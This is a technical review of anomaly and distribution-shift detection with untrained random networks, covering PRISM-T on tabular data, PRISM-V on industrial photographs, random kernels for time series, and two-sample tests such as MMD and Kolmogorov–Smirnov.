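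Yi and colleagues' detector for tables, PRISM-T, is a revised version with only one layer. It first standardises each column by subtracting the reference mean and dividing by the reference standard deviation, then multiplies the record by a random matrix to get 512 features. Each weight is a uniform random number between −1/√d and 1/√d, where d is the number of columns, so for the nine measurements it lies between −0.33 and 0.33.

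PRISM-T then normalises the two halves of the features differently. In one half, it rescales each record separately so that the record's features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (instance normalisation). If four features of a record are 1, 3, 2 and 2, they become −1.41, 1.41, 0 and 0. A record with features ten times as large (10, 30, 20 and 20) gives the same result. In the other half, it rescales each feature by that feature's mean and standard deviation over the reference set (batch normalisation), so the second record still stands out.

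A LeakyReLU follows, and then the Mahalanobis distance with λ = 0.001.

Using both kinds of normalisation brings a small gain. The mean AUROC was 86.2% with no normalisation, 86.1% with batch normalisation alone, and 86.4% with the half-and-half design.

### The comparison on ADBench

Yi and colleagues used the same 47 datasets as *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, but with a clean reference set. They used a random half of each dataset's normal records as the reference and tested on the other half plus all the anomalies. They left out ten other ADBench datasets made from images and text, because a pretrained network had produced their columns. All results are averages over five seeds.

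Their results also include AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises what share of the flagged records are real anomalies as the threshold drops. Random scoring gives an AUPRC equal to the share of anomalies in the test data, so a low figure can still be far better than chance.

| Detector | Neural network | Mean AUROC (%) | Mean AUPRC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM-T | Untrained | 86.4 | 65.9 |
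| DenoiserAD | Trained | 86.3 | 64.5 |
| DTE-NP | None | 86.3 | 65.5 |
| LUNAR | Trained | 85.9 | 68.0 |
| Kernel density estimation | None | 84.2 | 62.3 |
| Ryu's method | Untrained | 83.5 | 61.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the raw data | None | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Isolation forest | None | 79.8 | 49.3 |
| Deep Isolation Forest | Untrained | 76.2 | 48.2 |

Among the competing trained detectors, DenoiserAD has the highest AUROC. It scores records with a network trained to remove noise. LUNAR, which leads on AUPRC, trains a network to weigh a record's distances to its nearest neighbours.

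Yi and colleagues checked the differences with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the gaps between two detectors' scores across datasets, and corrected for the number of comparisons. PRISM-T did not differ significantly from DenoiserAD, DTE-NP or LUNAR on either measure, so its 0.1-point lead over DenoiserAD means very little, though this doesn't show that the detectors are equal. Kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every reference record, was 2.2 points behind PRISM-T in AUROC, and that difference was not significant either (p = 0.315). PRISM-T did differ significantly from Ryu's method (p = 0.015) and from both isolation forests (p < 0.001).

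DTE-NP is one of the strongest rivals to a random network, but it is only a few lines of arithmetic, with no network, training or random features. *On Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2023) introduced it and derived it from diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. It closely resembles a classical method that scores each record by its distance to its k nearest neighbours in the reference set. PRISM-T's advantage over DTE-NP is speed. A nearest-neighbour detector has to compare every new record with the stored reference records, whereas PRISM-T stores only a mean and a matrix. On an ordinary processor, PRISM-T scored records 18 to 156 times as fast as the nearest-neighbour and kernel detectors.

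Detector performance also varies widely among the 47 datasets, which an average doesn't show. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) lists results for 12 other detectors on individual ADBench datasets. On aloi, all 12 scored between 47% and 55%, about what guessing would give. On ionosphere, a set of radar measurements, the best exceeded 97%. On cardiotocography, isolation forest reached 74% and nearest neighbours only 62%, although nearest-neighbour methods do better on average with clean reference data. A factory with a single table of data can therefore learn little from the average about how well a detector will work on it. Yi and colleagues did not use the new benchmarks in *MacrOData* (2026), which contain thousands of tables and could show more clearly what kinds of data suit each detector.

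### Dividing the credit

Most of PRISM-T's performance comes from the Mahalanobis distance. With no network, the distance on the standardised data gives 82.4%. Adding the random layer without its LeakyReLU gives 83.2%, and adding the LeakyReLU gives 86.4%. Of the total gain over random scoring (50%), the distance accounts for 89%, the layer for 2% and the LeakyReLU for 9%. The LeakyReLU matters more on AUPRC, where the same three configurations score 56.8%, 59.4% and 65.9%.

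A linear layer that loses no information should have added nothing at the middle step, but the version without the LeakyReLU is not purely linear. It still contains the normalisation, which divides each record by its own spread. Either the normalisation or λ could have produced the extra 0.8 points, and there was no test with a purely linear layer.

Ryu's method scored only 1.1 points more than the distance on the raw data. The reason PRISM-T scored higher is unclear. Removing the normalisation lowers its score by 0.2 points. Two layers give 86.2% and three give 85.9%, so extra depth slightly lowers the score, as one would expect if each random layer pulls inputs closer together. Narrowing the layer from 512 to 128 features lowers the score by 0.8 points. None of these changes alone brings PRISM-T down to 83.5%. Doubling the width to 1,024 would add 0.2 points but make the covariance matrix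 four times as large.

The exact shape of the nonlinearity hardly matters. ReLU does as well as LeakyReLU, and tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, reaches 86.3%. A plain random ReLU layer without normalisation reaches 86.0%. Giving the Mahalanobis distance some nonlinear features seems to be what matters, because on its own it can only describe normal data as one ellipse.

The nearest-neighbour results support this reading. Nearest-neighbour scoring gets 85.4% with the random features and 86.3% without them (DTE-NP). The gap is not informative, because the two versions may use different numbers of neighbours. But the random features improved the Mahalanobis distance by 4 points and did not visibly help nearest neighbours, which can already follow curved data.

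Yi and colleagues' data only partly support their explanation for the gain, that a LeakyReLU turns extra spread into a shifted mean. They split the separation between normal and abnormal scores into a part due to the mean and a part due to spread. With the random layer, the part due to the mean, divided by the scatter of the scores, rose relative to the raw data on only 19 of the 47 datasets, while the part due to spread rose on 40. Total separation improved on 34 datasets but not on the other 13.

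### Whether nothing is learned

PRISM-T is "untrained" only in the sense that no data change its weights. It still uses the reference set to estimate the mean and covariance matrix of its 512 features, which have 512 and 131,328 distinct entries respectively, along with the means and standard deviations for the two rescaling steps. The random layer has 41,000 weights on average over the 47 datasets, so the detector contains more than three times as many fitted numbers as random ones. PRISM-T is so fast because computing the fitted numbers takes one pass through the data instead of thousands of training steps.

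Estimation also needs enough examples. The smallest ADBench dataset has 80 records, so its reference set has at most 40. Forty records vary around their mean in at most 39 directions. The estimated variance is zero in the other directions, of which there are at least 473, so with λ = 0.001 PRISM-T multiplies any squared deviation there by 1,000. The score then depends mostly on how far a record lies outside the directions that the reference records happen to span, and λ sets the weight of that distance.

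Yi and colleagues also chose the settings, using labels from three datasets, Pima, Fault and SpamBase. They picked the configuration by its results on these three and used it unchanged on every dataset. All three are among the 47 in the final average, while the rival methods ran with their default or published settings. If this choice raised the AUROC on each of the three by 5 points, the mean would rise by 15/47, or 0.3 points. That is more than the method's lead over DenoiserAD and DTE-NP, but far too little to explain its 4-point gain over the raw data, which would need 63 extra points on each of the three datasets. An engineer can apply the published settings to a new table without labels, so the use of labels in development is less of a concern.

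### When the reference set contains anomalies

That the reference set is clean is a stronger assumption. In the factory, somebody has to check that none of the 500 reference nuts is cracked, which amounts to labelling them. If some cracked nuts get in, they shift the mean towards themselves and increase the variance in that direction. Both effects lower the scores of later cracked nuts.

The size of the effect follows from the formula for the distance. Let a share ε of the reference set be anomalies of one kind, centred on the same point and spread out as much as the normal records. Let D be the distance of that point from the mean of a clean reference set. With the contaminated set, its squared distance becomes

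$$D_\varepsilon^2=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2D^2}{1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2}$$

Photograph B in the earlier example had a D of 3.16. If a tenth of the reference photographs were like B, its distance would fall to 2.06. More extreme anomalies lose more, because the squared distance cannot exceed (1 − ε)/ε, however large D is. For ε = 5%, this limit is 19.

A limit of 19 is very low when there are many features, because even a normal record deviates somewhat in every direction. With 512 Gaussian features, a normal record's squared distance averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. Anomalies that make up 5% of the reference set can add at most 19 to that, which limits the AUROC to about 66%. With 1% contamination the limit is about 99%. Anomalies scattered in many directions would do less damage, since each direction would gain less variance. The worst case is a recurring fault that an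 engineer is likely to want to catch, such as a worn tool that marks one nut in twenty in the same way.

Yi and colleagues did not test PRISM-T with a contaminated reference set. Xu and colleagues tested Deep Isolation Forest while varying the share of anomalies in the training data from 0% to 10%. All the detectors generally got worse as the share rose, but Deep Isolation Forest held up better than most of the other detectors on most of the datasets.

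*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* gives a rough idea of what might happen on ADBench. It compares unsupervised detectors, which are normally fitted to a dataset that still contains its anomalies. The anomalies make up 0.03% to 39.9% of the records. Three of the detectors also appear in Yi and colleagues' comparison.

| Detector | Mean AUROC with a clean reference set (%) | Mean AUROC in the unsupervised test (%) |
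|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 79.8 | 76.2 |
| One-class support vector machine | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| Kernel density estimation | 84.2 | 70.8 |

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the reference data. Nearest neighbours, which came close to DTE-NP with 86.3%, reached only 72.9% in the unsupervised test. The two studies may differ in other settings, so contamination may not explain all of each gap. Still, the methods that gain most from clean data lose their lead over isolation forest. PRISM-T's score also depends on every reference record, through the mean and the covariance, so its 86.4% should not be expected from a table that nobody has checked for anomalies. One possible fix is to drop the most extreme reference records and estimate the mean and covariance again, but how well this works on random features is an open question.

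No group outside the Sejong team and its co-authors appears to have published a replication of PRISM-T or of Ryu's method by early December 2026. Yi and colleagues ran the first broad test of Ryu's method, but Ryu took part in that test too. The code for both detectors is public and the benchmark is free, so a replication would take little effort. It would be worth doing because another team's results can differ from the developers' own. Deep Isolation Forest, for example, beat the ordinary isolation forest by 9 points in its developers' tests but lost to it by nearly 4 in another team's.

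## Random convolutional features for images and time series

Unlike the order of columns in a table, the arrangement of pixels in an image matters. PRISM-V, the image detector of Yi and colleagues, therefore uses convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position. All of its filters are random. It finds many cracks and scratches, though the best pretrained detectors make far fewer mistakes. Random networks have done much worse at detecting unfamiliar kinds of objects.

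### What a random filter responds to

Take a grey photograph and a filter of nine random weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.2&-0.6\\0.9&0.1&-0.7\\0.3&0.2&-0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

At each position, the layer multiplies the nine pixels under the filter by these weights and adds up the results. On clean metal with a brightness of 1 everywhere, the output is 0.1. A black vertical crack, one pixel wide, changes the output to 1.8 where it lies under the right-hand column of the filter and to −1.6 where it lies under the left-hand column. A horizontal crack keeps the output between −0.2 and 0.4. By chance, this filter responds mainly to vertical edges. The change in output is proportional to the crack's contrast with the metal.

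Most random filters respond to a mixture of patterns. Any three-by-three patch is a sum of nine basic patterns: uniform brightness, two gradients (left to right and top to bottom) and six finer textures. On average, a random filter puts a ninth of its squared weight on each. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so brightness varies most from patch to patch and the fine textures vary least. The raw output of a typical random filter therefore mostly follows brightness. A hairline crack shows up largely in the fine textures, which hardly vary among good nuts, and the Mahalanobis distance magnifies deviations of this kind.

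### From photograph to anomaly map

PRISM-V resizes the photograph, crops it to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through five random blocks, each with 128 filters, instance normalisation and a LeakyReLU. The filters in the first three blocks cover three by three positions. Those in the last two cover a single position and only mix the features at that position.

For images, instance normalisation rescales each feature's values over all positions in one photograph to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a new lamp makes every pixel 10% darker, the differences between the first block's outputs shrink by 10% and the normalisation restores them. PRISM-V can therefore barely detect the lighting change from the conveyor belt example, which is an advantage if the engineers only care about cracks.

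Between blocks, the network blurs the feature maps slightly and then keeps only some of the positions. Without the blur, moving a nut by one pixel could change the features a lot, because an edge could move from a position the network keeps to one it drops. Features in later blocks cover larger areas of the photograph.

PRISM-V stretches the maps from blocks 2 to 5 to a common grid of 112 by 112 positions and joins them, which gives 4 × 128 = 512 features at each position. Each position has its own reference mean and covariance matrix, so features at the edge of the thread are compared only with those of good nuts at the same place. To steady the estimates, PRISM-V averages each covariance matrix with those of the neighbouring positions and adds λ = 0.01 to the diagonal. The Mahalanobis distances form a map, which PRISM-V enlarges to the size of the photograph and smooths. The score for the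 whole image is the average of the highest 1% of pixel scores, or about 500 pixels.

PRISM-V needs no training and its network has few weights, but the detector takes a lot of memory because it also needs reference statistics. It estimates a covariance matrix as large as PRISM-T's at each of the 12,544 positions. These matrices contain more than 1.6 billion numbers in total, compared with 1.14 billion weights in the pretrained network that SubspaceAD uses.

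The estimates also rely on few photographs. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) lists reference sets ranging from 60 photographs of toothbrushes to 391 of hazelnuts in MVTec AD, the standard benchmark for industrial defects. Every set has fewer photographs than features, so the averaging over neighbours and the constant λ have to make up for the missing data. Averaging raised image-level AUROC by 1.8 percentage points on MVTec AD and by 1.3 on VisA, a second benchmark.

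### Results on industrial photographs

MVTec AD covers 15 kinds of object and texture, including metal nuts, screws and leather. VisA covers 12 kinds of object, including circuit boards and snacks. Yi and colleagues compared PRISM-V with detectors that use pretrained networks and with a variational autoencoder they trained to compress and restore the reference photographs.

| Detector | Weights | Image AUROC, MVTec AD (%) | Image AUROC, VisA (%) | Pixel AUROC, MVTec AD (%) | Region overlap, MVTec AD (%) |
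|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM-V | Random | 92.9 | 87.3 | 96.2 | 85.9 |
| Variational autoencoder | Trained on the reference set | 69.1 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 54.3 |
| SPADE | Pretrained | 79.9 | 79.7 | 96.8 | 92.4 |
| PaDiM | Pretrained | 96.7 | 90.6 | 97.5 | 92.3 |
| PatchCore | Pretrained | 98.9 | 94.7 | 97.9 | 92.3 |
| SubspaceAD | Pretrained | 99.2 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 95.7 |

PRISM-V easily beat the autoencoder. At image level it also beat SPADE, which uses pretrained features, so such features do not guarantee a better detector. PRISM-V is still far behind the best detector, SubspaceAD. On MVTec AD, PRISM-V ranks a defective and a good photograph in the wrong order in 7.1% of pairs, about nine times as often as SubspaceAD (0.8%). On VisA, the figures are 12.7% for PRISM-V and 1.8% for SubspaceAD.

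Yi and colleagues chose PRISM-V's settings on three MVTec AD categories (cable, hazelnut and carpet) and used them everywhere. As with PRISM-T, the effect on the MVTec AD average is probably small, since even 5 extra points on each of the three categories would add only 1 point. VisA includes none of the three, so the 87.3% there is a less biased estimate of how PRISM-V would do on a new product.

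### Why the pixel scores look better

On MVTec AD, PRISM-V is only 2.0 points behind SubspaceAD at pixel level but 9.8 points behind by region overlap. On VisA, the gaps are 2.4 and 23.8 points.

Pixel AUROC treats every pixel as a separate case, so a large defect counts for more than a small one. Region overlap gives every defect equal weight. At each threshold, it measures the share of each defect's pixels that score above the threshold and averages these shares over the defects. The final figure is the average of these results over a range of false alarm rates, usually from 0% to 30% of normal pixels.

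Suppose a test set has two defects, a scratch of 9,900 pixels and a pit of 100 pixels. A detector ranks the whole scratch above every normal pixel but scores the pit no differently from clean metal. Its pixel AUROC is 99.5%, because the pit makes up only 1% of the defective pixels. Its region overlap is 57.5%, the average of 100% for the scratch and 15% for the pit. The pit gets 15% because the detector flags the same fraction of the pit as of the clean metal.

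Blurred maps have a similar effect. If a halo around a defect scores higher than the defect and covers 1% of the normal pixels, pixel AUROC falls by 1 point and region overlap by 3.3, because region overlap is computed over a much shorter range of false alarm rates. On VisA's cashew photographs, PRISM-V had a pixel AUROC of 99.0% and a region overlap of 73.1%. Region overlap better indicates whether the detector finds small defects.

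### How much depends on the design

Ordinary image networks with random weights do not give results like these. Yi and colleagues took six detectors that normally use pretrained networks and replaced the weights with random ones, keeping the scoring unchanged. The averages below cover all 27 categories.

| Detector | Network | Image AUROC, pretrained (%) | Image AUROC, random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
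| PaDiM | Wide ResNet | 94.0 | 79.5 |
| AnomalyDINO | DINOv2, small | 98.3 | 77.3 |
| PatchCore | Wide ResNet | 97.0 | 76.6 |
| WinCLIP+ | CLIP | 94.2 | 73.0 |
| SubspaceAD | DINOv2, giant | 98.8 | 68.5 |
| SPADE | Wide ResNet | 79.8 | 60.8 |

PRISM-V's average is 90.4%. PaDiM also uses a separate Mahalanobis distance for each position, so most of its 10.9-point deficit probably comes from the network. Five of the six random networks did worse than the 77.7% that Yi and colleagues got from the Mahalanobis distance on raw pixels. *Exploring Plain ViT Reconstruction for Multi-class Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2023) had similarly found that a vision transformer with random weights did better than chance, but that pretrained weights were crucial.

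Instance normalisation and blurred downsampling improve PRISM-V much more together than separately. With ordinary max pooling and no normalisation, the average AUROC is 82.0%. Instance normalisation alone raises it by 1.3 points and blurred downsampling alone by 1.8, but the two together raise it by 8.4. The reason is unclear. On tabular data, instance normalisation alone made the untrained detector worse.

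The choice of score matters even more. On identical features, AUROC is 71.2% with straight-line distance, 79.3% with an isolation forest, 81.2% with nearest neighbours and 90.4% with the Mahalanobis distance. Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) found a likely reason in *SSD*, working with trained features. The directions with the most variance were the worst at separating normal images from anomalies, yet they dominate the straight-line distance. In random features, these directions probably reflect brightness.

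The contribution of the random filters themselves is less clear. The Mahalanobis distance on raw pixels accounts for 69% of the total gain over chance. Adding the network without its LeakyReLU accounts for another 25%, and the LeakyReLU for the remaining 6%. But the raw-pixel version uses only the 12 colour values of a two-by-two block at each position, while the network's features cover larger areas. Some of the 25% may therefore come from using a larger patch, or from normalisation and blurring. Yi and colleagues did not include a fairer baseline that scores larger patches of raw pixels.

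### Screws, capsules and macaroni

PRISM-V's image-level AUROC is above 90% in 12 of the 15 MVTec AD categories. It is 100% for toothbrushes, although that test set has only 42 photographs. The weak categories include screw in MVTec AD, and capsules and macaroni2 in VisA.

Misalignment is a likely cause. The screws lie at different angles, and each photograph of capsules or macaroni2 shows several loose pieces in varying positions. PRISM-V compares each position with the same position in the reference photographs, so it works best when the same part of the object is always in the same place.

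A simplified case with one feature shows how badly misalignment can affect detection. The feature averages 10 on metal and 0 on the background, with a standard deviation of 1 on both, and a crack lowers it from 10 to 6. If a position always shows metal, the crack has a distance of 4. If the position shows metal in half of the reference photographs and background in the other half, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 5.1. The crack then has a distance of 0.2 and intact metal a distance of 1.0, so the detector would rate the crack as more normal than intact metal.

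The results fit this explanation only in part. Screw is among the five best of all 27 categories for region overlap, so the map usually highlights the right place on defective screws. Misalignment could still make the image score unreliable, because that score depends on just 500 pixels. A defect-free screw at a rare angle may have that many high-scoring pixels, and they would hardly affect region overlap because they cover so little of the normal area. Very small defects could also produce this pattern, since they may not fill the 500 pixels.

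Alignment can't fully explain which categories have the worst region overlap. Capsules and macaroni2 are among the five worst, as alignment would predict, but so are fryum (a puffed snack) and chewing gum, whose photographs show a single piece in roughly the same place each time. In those two categories, the high scores spread along the normal edges of the object.

Yi and colleagues did not test the effect of alignment directly. This could be tested by rotating every screw to the same angle before scoring, or by comparing each patch with reference patches from anywhere in the photograph, as PatchCore does. Comparing patches at fixed positions can also help detect a misplaced or missing component, which appears in some of the transistor photographs. In the transistor category, PRISM-V had a higher pixel AUROC than five of the six pretrained detectors.

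### Surface defects and unfamiliar objects

The defects discussed so far are low-level anomalies. A bolt among nuts is a semantic anomaly, which is harder for random features to detect because the bolt's texture may be no different from the nuts' texture.

Sehwag and colleagues tested a randomly initialised network on semantic anomalies, treating each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The random network averaged an AUROC of 57.5%, while their trained one reached 90.0%. The random network scored 77.4% with aeroplanes as the normal class and 73.8% with ships, but 44.1% with cars or cats, which is worse than guessing. Aeroplanes and ships usually appear against plain sky or water, which simple features can pick up, whereas cars come in many colours and settings. In tests by Leroux and Simoens, a one-class support vector machine on the pixels averaged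 a similar 57.4% and also fell below 50% on cars.

The main text of *SSD* does not give the scoring rule for the random network, and on PRISM-V's features the choice of rule made a 19-point difference. The 57.5% may therefore understate what random features can do. On the same task, Leroux and Simoens got 67.6% with a sparse random network that is fully connected rather than convolutional, which is better but still far below the trained networks. Their random networks did well on handwritten digits (91.5%) and on small pictures of clothing (91.8%), where the outline of the object largely determines its class. However, principal component analysis, a simple linear compression method, reached 91.9% on the digits.

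Random convolutional features contain information about the kind of object. *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (2018) cites earlier classifiers with random filters that labelled 53.2% and 74.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. The higher accuracy may depend on training more than the last layer. These classifiers used labels to learn which combinations of features separate horses from cars, whereas an anomaly detector has only normal examples. The Mahalanobis distance rescales feature directions by their variance, but variance alone doesn't show which directions distinguish one kind of object from another.

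Pretraining supplies some of that knowledge. *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2021) used a network that others had trained without labels on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. With no further training, the network reached 93.8% on the same CIFAR-10 task. Some pairs of classes remained difficult. With cats as the normal class, its AUROC for detecting dogs was only 58.4%.

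Yi and colleagues report no test of PRISM-V on CIFAR-10. Its reference statistics for fixed positions would probably suit that dataset poorly, because the animals and vehicles appear in many poses. So far, random image features have given good results only for surface defects and simple outlines, and an engineer should not expect the same for unfamiliar objects.

### Random kernels for time series

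A vibration sensor on the machine produces a series of readings, and a one-dimensional filter can slide along it in the same way. The best-known method of this kind, introduced in *ROCKET* (2019), typically draws 10,000 random filters, each with 7, 9 or 11 weights. Each filter also has a random dilation, the spacing between the readings it uses. With a dilation of 7, a filter of nine weights spans 57 readings. As *Bake off redux* (2023) explains, ROCKET keeps the largest output of each filter and the share of positions where the output is positive. A linear classifier then learns from labelled series how to weight these 20,000 features.

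ROCKET classified series as accurately as the best methods of its time with a fraction of the computation. But it is a classifier, so it benefits from labels, as the random image classifiers do. Its two numbers also leave out when a pattern occurred, so a knock gives nearly the same features whether it comes early or late in the machine's cycle. *Data-Efficient Spectral Classification of Hyperspectral Data Using MiniROCKET and HDC-MiniROCKET* (2025) cites work by Schlegel and colleagues, who built a dataset on which MiniROCKET, a faster and mostly deterministic successor to ROCKET, did little better than guessing.

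Detectors based on this idea need a different last step. *CRAFTIIF* (2026) replaces ROCKET's filters with random wavelets, short waves whose responses measure specific properties, such as the strength of vibration at one frequency or the size of a sudden jump. Four groups of isolation forests, each for a different type of anomaly, then score these features. Users can therefore tell what type of anomaly set off an alarm, which they couldn't tell from the response of an arbitrary random filter.

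*Set Features for Anomaly Detection* (Cohen, Tzachor and Hoshen, 2023) describes SINBAD, a detector that uses random projections instead of a neural network for time series. It cuts each series into short windows at several time scales and multiplies every window by the same random matrix. For each projection, it makes a histogram of the resulting values within the series. The histogram counts are the series' features, and the anomaly score is a Mahalanobis distance to similar reference series.

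Cohen and colleagues tested SINBAD on five collections of recordings, including racket sports, pen movements and simulated epileptic seizures. In each test, one activity or character was normal and the others were anomalies. SINBAD averaged an AUROC of 96.8%, against 94.4% for the best trained detector, and came first on four of the five collections. These anomalies are new kinds of activity, so random features can detect some semantic novelty when the kinds differ in their short-term patterns. The image results are not evidence for untrained features, because they came from a pretrained network. Cohen and colleagues also warn that SINBAD scores whole series and is not particularly effective for local anomalies, such as one odd spike in an otherwise normal recording.

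## Comparing batches of data with untrained encoders

The engineers have to compare a batch of new photographs with a batch of old ones to notice a change such as the new lamp above the conveyor belt. Statistical tests for such changes lose sensitivity when each photograph has thousands of values, so it helps to reduce the photographs to short embeddings first. An untrained encoder can do this without training data.

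### Comparing whole embeddings

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, measures whether photographs resemble others in their own batch more than those in the other batch. It uses a kernel, a function that converts the distance between two embeddings into a similarity. Rabanser and colleagues used

$$\kappa(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\sigma}$$

which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. They set σ to the median distance between embeddings in the two batches combined. For m old embeddings x and n new embeddings x′, the estimate is

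$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\kappa(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\kappa(x'_i,x'_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x_i,x'_j)$$

The first two terms are the average similarities within the old batch and within the new one. The last term subtracts twice the average similarity between the batches.

Suppose the embedding has one feature, with values of 0 and 1 for two old photographs and 3 and 4 for two new ones. The median distance is 2.5, so photographs that differ by 1 have a similarity of 0.67. The average similarity is 0.67 within each batch and 0.065 between the batches, so the estimate is 1.21.

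To decide whether 1.21 is unusually large, the engineers shuffle the photographs into two new batches and compute the estimate again. Four photographs can form two pairs in only three ways. The true split gives the largest estimate of the three, but that would happen a third of the time by chance, so four photographs can't establish a shift. With five photographs in each batch there are 126 splits, so a p-value below the usual 5% limit is possible.

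With enough data, this test can detect any difference between two populations of embeddings. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, point out that such generality often makes a test less sensitive when data are limited. The kernel also relies on straight-line distance, so with random features it probably responds mostly to brightness. That helps it detect a new lamp but could hide a change in fine texture.

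### Testing one feature at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares a single feature between the batches. For every value z, it takes the share of old photographs whose feature is at most z and the same share for the new ones, and finds the largest gap:

$$Z=\sup_z\,\lvert F_p(z)-F_q(z)\rvert$$

If 40 of 100 old photographs and 62 of 100 new ones have a value of at most 30, the gap is at least 0.22. For batches of this size, chance produces a gap above 0.19 about 5% of the time, so 0.22 would count as a shift.

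With 32 independent features, however, chance would produce at least one such gap in about 80% of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of features, which gives each feature a threshold of 0.16%. This raises the required gap to 0.27, so a gap of 0.22 is no longer significant. The correction keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5% even when the features depend on one another, but it makes real shifts harder to detect.

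Separate tests also miss changes in how features vary together. In the example of photographs A and B, each feature had a variance of 4 and the covariance between them was 3.2. If the correlation disappeared, neither feature would look different on its own. Random mixing partly solves this problem because it combines features. For example, a test on the sum of the two features could detect that its variance had fallen from 14.4 to 8.

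### Ten simulated shifts

In *Failing Loudly*, first posted in 2018, Rabanser and colleagues used MNIST and CIFAR-10 to compare raw pixels with several shorter representations. Principal component analysis, a sparse random projection, an untrained encoder and a trained autoencoder each reduced an image to 32 numbers. The two encoders had the same design, with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. A trained classifier gave ten numbers, its estimated probabilities for the ten classes.

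The team simulated ten kinds of shift: three strengths of random noise, three strengths of rotation, movement and zoom, adversarial changes (small pixel changes computed to mislead a classifier), removal of images from one class, and two combinations. Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. They repeated the tests on five random splits of the data and counted how often each test detected a shift at the 5% level.

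| Representation | Kernel test, 100 images (%) | Kernel test, 1,000 images (%) | Per-feature tests, 1,000 images (%) | Per-feature tests, 10,000 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 28 | 55 | 54 | 72 |
| Principal components | 38 | 55 | 54 | 63 |
| Sparse random projection | 31 | 54 | 55 | 68 |
| Untrained encoder | 43 | 61 | 56 | 77 |
| Trained autoencoder | 38 | 59 | 55 | 69 |
| Classifier outputs | 35 | 50 | 70 | 79 |

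With the kernel test, the untrained encoder was the best representation or tied for best at every batch size. At 1,000 images it led the trained autoencoder by two percentage points, which is too little to mean much because it amounts to about six runs out of 300. The sparse random projection is a more informative comparison, because it is also random and keeps the same 32 numbers per image. It did no better than raw pixels, as one might expect, since a projection loses some of the signal. The encoder's convolutions and nonlinear functions therefore seem to have helped more than training did.

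The choice of test mattered as much as the representation. With 1,000 images, the classifier's outputs were the worst representation for the kernel test and by far the best for the per-feature tests. Results also differed widely between shifts, which the averages don't show. The next table compares the best representation for each test with 1,000 images.

| Shift | Untrained encoder, kernel test (%) | Classifier outputs, per-feature tests (%) |
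|---|---|---|
| Noise, standard deviation 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Noise, standard deviation 10 | 30 | 23 |
| Noise, standard deviation 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Small rotation, movement and zoom | 63 | 70 |
| Medium rotation, movement and zoom | 70 | 90 |
| Large rotation, movement and zoom | 87 | 97 |
| Adversarial changes | 40 | 83 |
| Images removed from one class | 30 | 40 |
| Medium image change and removal | 87 | 100 |
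| Medium image change, one class only | 100 | 100 |

The untrained encoder was ahead only on medium and strong noise. For the weakest noise, its detection rate was close to the 5% that false alarms alone would produce. The classifier's large lead on adversarial changes makes sense, because those changes are meant to alter a classifier's outputs. With the untrained encoder, the kernel test detected 78% of shifts that affected all the relevant images, but only 44% of those that affected a tenth of them.

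### Missing classes

Both methods did poorly when Rabanser and colleagues removed images of one class, such as the zeros in MNIST. This shift is hard to detect because zeros make up only about 10% of the images. Removing all of them lowers their share by 10 percentage points, removing half lowers it by 4.7, and removing a tenth by 0.9.

With 10,000 old images, 1,000 new ones and a Bonferroni correction for ten outputs, even a perfect classifier would trigger an alarm only if the share of zeros changed by about 5.7 points. Only removing all the zeros changes it that much. With 10,000 new images the threshold falls to 2.4 points, so removing half the zeros is also detectable. A perfect classifier should therefore detect about one third of the shifts with 1,000 new images and two thirds with 10,000. The real classifier detected 40% and 70%, so much of the difficulty comes from sampling error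 rather than the representation.

Untrained encoders also separate classes poorly, which makes a missing class harder to detect. Removing a class changes the average embedding only to the extent that the class's embeddings differ from the rest. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024) scores how well automatically formed clusters match the true classes, with 100 for a perfect match. An untrained ResNet-50, a standard image network, scored 6 on CIFAR-10 and 50 on MNIST, compared with 12 and 75 for raw pixels.

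### Harmless shifts

Two-sample tests can also raise alarms about harmless shifts. For the tilt of the sixes in MNIST, Rabanser and colleagues found a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ after correction for the 784 pixels.

They found another harmless shift in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from all sides. They used photographs taken at angles from 0° to 175° as the old data and those from 180° to 355° as the new data. The tests detected a shift, but found none after the angles were shuffled. The classifier recognised the objects just as well from the new angles.

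To find out whether a shift was harmful, they trained a second network to tell old images from new ones. They then obtained true labels for the images that this network most confidently identified as new, and checked the original classifier's accuracy on them. This required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images.

Later researchers tried to do without labels. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) argues that what matters is whether predicting on the new data requires different classifier weights. The test in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) applies a related idea. It trains copies of a classifier to stay correct on familiar data while disagreeing with the original on the new batch. If the copies disagree more on the new batch than on a fresh batch of familiar data, what the original learned provides little support for its answers on the new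 data. With 100 unlabelled images, the test almost perfectly distinguished CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs.

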